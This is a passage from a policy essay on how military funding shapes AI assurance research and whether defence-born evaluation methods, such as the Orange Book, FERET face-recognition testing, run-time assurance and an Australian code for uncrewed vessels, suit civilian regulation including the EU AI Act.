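Two of the researchers, Gururaja and Widder, also worked on the later study of Pentagon solicitations, which cites the interviews as evidence that DARPA's switch "meaningfully affected the course and culture" of the field. The original study makes a weaker claim, that the focus on metrics took over "in part" because of DARPA's conditions, and 26 recollections can support little more than that.

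The same study also gives an example of influence from outside defence. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the archive cited BERT, a language model from Google, and no other work had come near that share in a single year. Interviewees also described shared software as a kind of hidden funding, because it makes some projects easier to do than others. AI Forge could have a similar effect. It offers universities computing power and access to the companies' most advanced models, and a team that can study such a model for free has less reason to study a drone's landing network.

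### How much of the money is military

No public figure gives defence's share of spending on AI assurance, so the nearest substitute is a count of grants for AI in general. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) identifies 19,459 AI grants in a database of 235,692 competitive grants that American agencies awarded between January 2017 and May 2023. The third column below gives each agency's share of those AI grants.

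| Agency | AI grants | Share of all federal AI grants | AI's share of the agency's own grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,800 | 45% | 13% |
| Navy | 2,300 | 12% | 28% |
| National Institutes of Health | 2,000 | 10% | 2% |
| All others | about 6,400 | 33% | varies |

The last row mixes the rest of the Pentagon with civilian agencies such as NASA and the Department of Energy. Defence therefore awarded at least 12% of the grants, and less than 45% even if every grant in that row was military, so civilian agencies awarded more than half. But the military agencies gave a much larger share of their grants to AI than the civilian ones did. The share was about a quarter at both the Army and the Air Force, and more than 30% at DARPA.

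These figures count grants rather than dollars and leave out procurement contracts, such as the one that pays Kitware to test theories in AIQ. They also cover all of AI, including image processing, so defence's share of assurance work alone could be much higher. Nobody seems to have counted it. But Schoeberl and Dohmen also found that military agencies tend to favour companies. Seven of the ten agencies that gave the largest share of their AI grants to companies belonged to the Pentagon, compared with none of the ten that gave the largest share to universities.

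Widder and colleagues report that the Pentagon had 41.2% of all federal research and development money in 2022. This often-quoted figure is also a misleading measure of defence's influence on civilian research, because basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Pentagon's share, or about 4% of the federal total at most. The rest went mainly to developing and upgrading equipment, which few professors do.

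Some universities depend on defence much more than the average. Carnegie Mellon, one of the world's main centres of AI research, got 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 university figure cited by Widder and colleagues. It ranked third among all universities for defence money. It is unclear whether the 42% includes the Software Engineering Institute, where the Simplex design for run-time assurance began. If it does, the ordinary departments may depend on defence a good deal less.

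Even so, a university that depends on the Pentagon cannot easily ignore what it asks for. The university's policy is that researchers should normally be free to publish their results, but this does not protect their choice of subject. Its researchers have still done civilian work. Philip Koopman was on the faculty when he led the drafting of UL 4600, a civilian standard, and four of the five people who carried out the benchmark interviews worked there, with support from NSF.

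These sums are hard to compare with spending on AI safety in 2025 and 2026, because funders define the subject differently and some publish no figures. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the agency's AI spending at more than $700 million a year, and the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024. Neither figure separates safety from other AI work.

If AI Forge made ten awards a year at the first round's limit, it would spend $15 million, which is about 2% of NSF's budget for AI but similar to the size of several other safety programmes. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million through its 2025 call. In July of that year Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities.

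AI companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, and much of what they call safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is also product development. They very probably spend more than AI Forge does. Thirty researchers at $500,000 a year each would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing.

Companies and charities already pay for interpretability research, and any company that sells AI agents has a reason to stop strangers from hijacking them. It is therefore hard to accept DARPA's general claim that the challenges are "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The claim is more plausible for problems that only armed forces have, such as restoring a system during an enemy attack.

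### Adding, displacing and relabelling

Even exact totals would not show what the money had changed. Suppose a university group that studies why networks misread X-rays wins an AI Forge award and reports eight people working on interpretability. Four were already doing this work, and the award only relabelled it. Three used to write safety tests for hospital software, so the award displaced that work. One is a new researcher whom the group could not otherwise have hired. The sponsor can point to eight people, but the award changed what four of them do and added only one to the group. If she came from a civilian laboratory that could not replace her, the award added nobody to the field as a whole.

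Each of these effects has probably happened somewhere. The HACMS helicopter looks like an addition. The fate of neural networks before 2011 may be a case of displacement. AI Forge will cause at least a little displacement, because each project leader must spend 20% of her working time on the project instead of other work.

Relabelling is the easiest to overlook. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. NSF now states on its website that it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s. Anyone who counted grants by keyword would find a boom in super intelligence in late 2026, even if the research itself had not changed. The White House ordered this change, not the Pentagon, but researchers who reword proposals to suit a military sponsor can distort a count in the same way.

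There are signs that AI Forge will attract existing work. DARPA asked universities for their past achievements in its three subjects, and CU Boulder collected "relevant expertise" and "past performance" from its staff for a joint reply (*NSF-DARPA Request for Information*). Most funders want evidence of competence, so this proves little by itself. The short timetable is stronger evidence, because a group can hardly train a new doctoral student in a one-year project.

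An outsider sometimes cannot tell whether defence money adds to civilian research or replaces civilian funding. TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI that NSF and NIST set up in 2023, reports a $1.8 million DARPA award to researchers in Maryland and New York for measuring the robustness of language models. The award may have paid for experiments that the group could not otherwise have afforded. It may also have paid for work that the civilian institute was set up to do, and freed civilian money for something else.

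The ranked list of abstracts that the Governing Council considered would be the best data for telling the effects apart. Teams just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a difference between them after the decision would probably come from the award.

| Effect | Winners' work on the subject | Narrow losers' work on the subject | Winners' other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same |
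| Displacing | Rises | Stays the same | Falls |
| Relabelling | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Comparing teams that won an award with teams that applied and lost would require staff lists, grants and papers from several years before the award to several years after. Researchers would have to read the papers instead of counting keywords. They would also have to include universities that never applied, because losing teams may have changed direction in order to apply, and a comparison of applicants alone would miss that influence. With only a few awards a year, the comparison will not settle much quickly, and losing teams can apply again or find another sponsor.

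NSF could answer part of the question now by publishing how much it contributes to AI Forge and where the money comes from. If it took the money from its other AI programmes, some civilian work has already been lost, whatever the winning teams do.

Relabelling will probably dominate in the first round, because teams already working on a subject are best placed to deliver within twelve months. Displacement would be a greater concern after several rounds, if universities began hiring people with the next list of challenges in mind.

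## Do methods born in defence suit civilian standards?

The most developed method for judging an autonomous machine is sometimes one that armed forces paid for. A civilian regulator could save years of work by copying it. But the regulator's problem may differ from the military's in who threatens the machine, who gets hurt when it fails, what safe fallback it has, and who may see the evidence.

### What has to match

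Suppose a health service wants to use the cargo drone to carry blood samples between hospitals. The army tested it against painted false pads and jammed radio links. The hospitals have more reason to worry about a visitor walking onto the pad or a motor failing in its eighth year of service. If they copy the army's tests unchanged, they will pay for protection against an enemy they don't have and learn little about these risks.

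The people at risk also differ. Unlike a volunteer soldier, who has accepted some danger as part of the job, someone who lives beside a hospital has not agreed to have drones overhead. This difference affects which measure of risk a tester should calculate. Khlaaf and Myers West define individual risk as one person's chance of dying in a year, whereas a commander might add up the total harm.

Suppose each drone landing has a one in 100 million chance of killing the person who lives next to the pad. A fleet that makes 500 landings a day makes 182,500 a year, so the expected number of deaths is about 0.0018 a year. If the fleet uses 50 pads equally, each neighbour's yearly risk is about 1 in 27,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 10,000 that Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power. If every drone uses the same pad, its one neighbour has a yearly risk of about 1 in 550. A civilian regulator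 should refuse the second arrangement, even though the expected number of deaths is the same in both.

Run-time assurance works only if there is a safe action for the trusted backup to take, and whether there is one depends on the machine and its surroundings.

Finally, a commander can rely on a classified report because they are entitled to read it and are accountable for the decision. But a civilian approval has to be convincing to people without security clearances, including insurers, courts and nearby residents.

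### The Orange Book and a bank ledger

In 1985 the Department of Defense issued the final version of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book after its cover. Evaluators at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, used it to grade systems from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required a formally verified design.

Systems graded B1 or higher had to enforce rules about secrecy. Every file carried a label, such as "confidential" or "secret", and every user had a clearance. Users could not read files above their clearance. A program handling secret data also could not write to a confidential file, because it might copy secret data there.

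David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, objected in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses usually care less about who reads their data than about who changes it. This second concern is called integrity. It differs from secrecy because, for example, an employee could falsify a bank ledger without any outsider reading it.

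Suppose the accounts at a branch held £1,000,000 last night. Customers have since paid in £50,000 and taken out £30,000, so the accounts should now hold

1,000,000 + 50,000 − 30,000 = £1,020,000

A clerk whose job lets her see every account adds £10,000 to her own. She has read nothing above her clearance and copied nothing to a lower level, so she has broken neither secrecy rule, but the accounts now add up to £1,030,000, which is £10,000 more than before. In their simplest form, the secrecy rules would be disastrous for a bank, because they would even let someone with no clearance write to a secret file, since adding to a file reveals none of its contents.

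Clark and Wilson's solution was to stop people from editing balances directly. Staff may change the ledger only through approved programs, such as one that moves £100 from one account to another, and a separate program checks that the totals agree. A clerk could still record a false deposit of £10,000 and the totals would agree, so the bank also has different people record deposits and count the cash. *Commercial Security* explains that a company's data describe things outside the computer, such as stock or money, so someone can count those things and compare the result with the records.

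Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* credit the paper with shifting the field's focus from military policies to other needs. The military evaluators took it seriously too. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in October 1987 in response to the paper. The National Computer Security Center co-sponsored the meeting with the civilian agency that later became NIST and two professional bodies.

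Clark and Wilson were right about the bank, but they objected to the Orange Book's policy, and the idea of independent evaluators who award grades survived. The Orange Book tied the two together, so a bank that wanted the strongest evidence about its software had to buy military secrecy labels as well. In 1991 Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands published joint criteria that separated what a product does from how thoroughly evaluators have checked it. The Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999, kept that separation. A supplier can now specify integrity and still ask for a demanding evaluation, so civilians can use the military method while replacing the threat it assumed with their own.

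### From drug smugglers to passport photographs

Face recognition needed less adaptation, at least at first. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* describes a programme that the Pentagon's counterdrug technology office funded with more than $6.5 million from 1993 to 1998. The programme was meant to help security, intelligence and police staff identify people. At the time, researchers often reported that their systems recognised over 95% of faces, but they usually tested them on their own collections of fewer than 50 people, so nobody could compare the results fairly.

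The FERET team photographed 1,199 people, some of them again more than a year later. Researchers received part of the collection to work with, while the testers kept the rest back (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996, *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*). Teams with Pentagon contracts had to take the tests, and other groups could take them without funding. In the last round, in September 1996, each program compared 3,323 pictures with 3,816 others, making more than 12 million pairs.

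Passport offices, like drug investigators, need to know whether two photographs show the same person. Phillips and colleagues already listed cash machines and driving licences among the possible uses. The method also suited outsiders because the Army published its procedures and results.

Control then passed to civilians in stages. In 2000, two Navy centres ran the first test of commercial products, which NIST had designed on the FERET model, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000*. NIST carried out the 2002 test with DARPA and the counterdrug office, in response to two laws on terrorism and border security. It now runs the tests continuously, although it paused them in 2025, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported. It was publishing results again by March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST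 FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Civilian tests mainly had to add a measure of how errors differ between groups of people. In one of FERET's two scenarios, a program would pick out the 20 most similar faces in a police collection and a trained officer would make the decision. The September 1996 round reported results by lighting and the time between photographs, but not by demographic group. NIST later examined demographic differences in nearly 200 programs, using over 18 million pictures. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now gives each program's error rates by age, sex and region of birth.

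Suppose police search a collection of 10,000 people who share the suspect's sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. At that rate, 10,000 independent comparisons produce an average of 0.3 false matches per search, and about 26% of searches produce at least one. For a group with ten times the error rate, the average is 3, and about 95% of searches produce at least one. The overall rate does not show this difference. People whom the police stop because of a false match never agreed to that risk, so a civilian standard needs separate figures for each group.

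A good test can also help spread a technology that some people don't want. *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* argues that the War on Drugs provided the main justification for improving automated face recognition. NIST's tests can show which program makes the fewest mistakes, but whether a city should put one in its railway stations is a decision for someone with public authority, as Starr would have said.

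### Australia's code for uncrewed vessels

Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, which received defence money, wrote for civilian operators from the beginning. Its code of practice, published in April 2022, covers the design, construction, survey and operation of vessels with nobody on board. Horne (2022), writing for the centre in *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation*, explains that the code was needed because the law defines a crew as people on board and marine surveyors generally lack the skills to check software.

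Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024), in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, list what the code requires of a builder. The builder must describe what the vessel will do and where, assess the risks in its design, and set up a safety management system. The builder must also work out what crew the operation needs, show that the vessel complies with the international rules for preventing collisions, and complete a design record. Further chapters of the code apply depending on the type of vessel.

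Stotz and colleagues work for Gibbs & Cox Australia, which applied the code to a 5.85-metre vessel. They found the code's worked examples very helpful. Failure modes and effects analysis, which traces what happens when each part breaks, was less useful, and they discovered more risks while writing operating procedures and emergency plans. The analysis was still worth doing because it identified areas the other work had missed. This is only one project, but it suggests that even well-established hazard methods need people who are thinking about how they will use the machine.

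The regulator, the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), does not seem to have adopted the code as its own standard. Under both the code and AMSA's guidance, the vessel's top speed of 17 knots suggested that it needed a full certificate of survey. After discussions with AMSA, the company planned to seek an exemption under AMSA's guidance instead.

AMSA considers such applications individually. It expects a small uncrewed vessel to be designed to stay afloat if its largest compartment is damaged, and a rescue vessel to be able to help within six hours. The owner must put a competent person in charge, and someone must analyse possible failures in the steering, the engines and any system that automation affects. The guidance doesn't mention the Australian code. *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels* (Horne, Grimley and colleagues, 2024)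 calls the code voluntary and reports that all autonomous vessels under the domestic commercial rules had so far relied on exemptions. Builders can use the code to prepare an application, but following it does not guarantee approval.

AMSA has been more receptive to another of the centre's ideas. In 2023 it approved a test range near Townsville where developers can try out small uncrewed vessels without applying for a permit, according to MarineLink's *Australia Creates Permit-Free, Autonomous Marine Tech Test Area* (2023).

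Defence money supported Trusted Autonomous Systems, but much of the code's content had civilian origins. According to the organisation's survey page, a Queensland government initiative funded the code. Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles* reported that the team planned to begin by reviewing similar codes, including a British one that comes from industry and is also voluntary.

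Defence and civil law differ more fundamentally in who chooses the standards. Horne writes that in Australian defence, the manager responsible for a vessel proposes the standards it will meet, based on what the vessel has to do. Civil law starts from requirements that apply to everyone, and an owner who cannot meet them must ask for an exception. A vessel could therefore meet every standard in its defence safety case and still leave AMSA with unanswered questions, because nobody had to choose the standards AMSA would have chosen.

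International rules may eventually matter more than the Australian code. Shipping Australia's *A revolutionary turning point in maritime history* reports that the International Maritime Organization has adopted a code for autonomous ships. Like the Australian code, it is not binding. Shipping Australia's *IMO's Safety Committee makes headway on Autonomous Shipping Code* (2025) gives January 2032 as the earliest date for a mandatory version.

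### A car cannot climb away

An aircraft heading for the ground usually has one good option, pulling up, but a car in traffic may have none. ASTM developed its run-time assurance standard, F3269, with uncrewed aircraft in mind. Its scope mentions crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems but not road vehicles.

Braking in response to a fault can lead to a collision. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 metres a second when its monitor detects a fault in the neural network that steers it. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56 metres. A driver 40 metres behind at the same speed takes a second and a half to react, covering 45 metres, and then brakes equally hard. She hits the stationary car at about 9 metres a second, or 32 kilometres an hour.

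If the driverless car brakes half as hard, the driver behind has time to stop. But the car then needs 113 metres of clear road, which it may not have if something on the road ahead caused the network failure. Even a successful stop could leave the car in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or in the fast lane at night.

The recovery function must detect what is behind the car, whether the hard shoulder is free, and what kind of road the car is on. Cameras and neural networks usually provide that information. F3269 requires a trustworthy recovery function, so putting another network inside it brings back the original problem of showing that a network can be trusted.

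An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how a fallback can cause harm. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over, which would have been sensible after many collisions, and dragged her about six metres.

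Run-time assurance can still be useful for cars. In a car park, at walking pace, stopping is nearly always safe, and simple sensors can often detect an obstacle directly ahead. A manufacturer can also restrict the car to roads where it has somewhere to stop. But the aviation standard's main attraction is that a small, simple backup can make a complicated system safe, and for a car on a motorway the backup is not simple. A better starting point is a safety case for the whole vehicle, as UL 4600 requires, which can include run-time assurance as part of its argument.

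### What outsiders may see

Military secrecy can limit a method's civilian use, and the effect depends on what the sponsor withholds. Publication restrictions, such as those on SABER's researchers, can keep the findings from civilian engineers.

Export controls affect who may take part. Under American law, an engineer who shows controlled technical data to a foreign colleague may be exporting it, even if they work in the same American office. Published research is generally exempt, so DARPA's expectation that AIQ would be open fundamental research is valuable to civilians. A theorem from such a programme can be shared with an international standards committee. The results of testing it on a missile probably can't be shared, so the committee may receive the method without the best evidence about whether it works.

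Classified test data cause the greatest difficulty. Suppose an army tests a drone's safety monitor in 10,000 flights under jamming. The monitor acts too late in 12 of them, and the army announces only that the monitor passed. A civil regulator would want to know about those 12 flights. If they all took place between tall buildings, the monitor may be unsuitable for a city despite its low overall failure rate. The regulator could employ people with security clearances to read the report, but it could not then explain its decision to a resident who objected.

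Some secrecy is useful, however. FERET's testers hid part of their collection so that nobody could tune a program to it, and civilian evaluators do the same. Outsiders could still judge the test because they knew who ran it, how it worked and what the scores were. The Army also restricted the pictures to researchers in the United States, which Phillips and colleagues attribute to a civilian concern, legal issues over people's rights to images of their own faces.

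Armed forces could therefore share a good deal without helping an enemy, by describing the type of failure and the conditions but leaving out the weapon and the frequency that jammed it. DOT&E's unclassified annual reports did some of this for American weapons until the office removed them from its website in 2026.

### Civilian methods in uniform

Civilian standards also influence defence methods. The Pentagon's 2023 Responsible AI Toolkit draws on the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST wrote for civilian use. Horne and colleagues describe new Australian naval rules that combine international shipping rules with defence ones. In the part for uncrewed vessels, the Australian Department of Defence's *Division 5*, the navy sets mandatory goals and provides technical standards, a code of practice and classification rules as ways to meet them.

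Borrowing civilian rules for military use has advantages. Merchant shipping has far more vessels than any navy, so its rules are based on experience of more accidents and repairs. A supplier who sells to both markets can also produce one set of evidence for both.

The civilian rules for preventing collisions assume that other ships show their lights and try to avoid a crash, but an enemy captain may do neither. A navy that adopts those rules for an uncrewed vessel still needs to test it against someone who exploits them, for instance by repeatedly crossing the vessel's path to force it to turn away.

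It can also be hard to tell which set of rules applies. Under Australian law, a vessel is exempt from civil regulation as a "defence vessel" only if it meets conditions such as being under military command, or serves as a naval auxiliary. Horne notes that companies build and test many vessels for the navy with civilian operators, so those vessels usually remain under AMSA. She recommends a wider exemption, partly so that developers can concentrate on defence needs rather than "commercial safety factors". That would save developers time, but people in nearby boats would face the same danger under either set of rules.

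### The AI Act's military exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers reasoned that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for weapons.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. An army can buy a face recognition system for the gate of a base without following the act. If the police later use the same system to search for suspects, the act applies and the system will normally count as high-risk. The supplier then needs evidence about its training data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight, among other things. An army's test report might help with accuracy, but it would be less likely to contain what a civilian assessor needs on the rights of the people in the pictures, since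 nobody had to collect it.

A company that hopes to sell to both civilian and military buyers has a reason to meet civilian requirements from the start. This could bring civilian methods into European defence without a law requiring it. A company that sells only to armies has no such reason and must follow whatever its own government demands.

The act describes the requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. A manufacturer that follows an approved standard can presume it has met the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by 2025 but were still writing them in late 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed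 to move the date to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The delay gives the drafters time to consider methods from defence, some of which would suit civilian standards. The act requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, and GARD's researchers studied both. Their tools are public, so a European assessor can run them without a security clearance or an export licence. But GARD's recovery score can be high even for a network that performs badly when it isn't under attack. A European standard that used the tools would need its own pass mark, based on how many mistakes the system makes in use and whom they affect.
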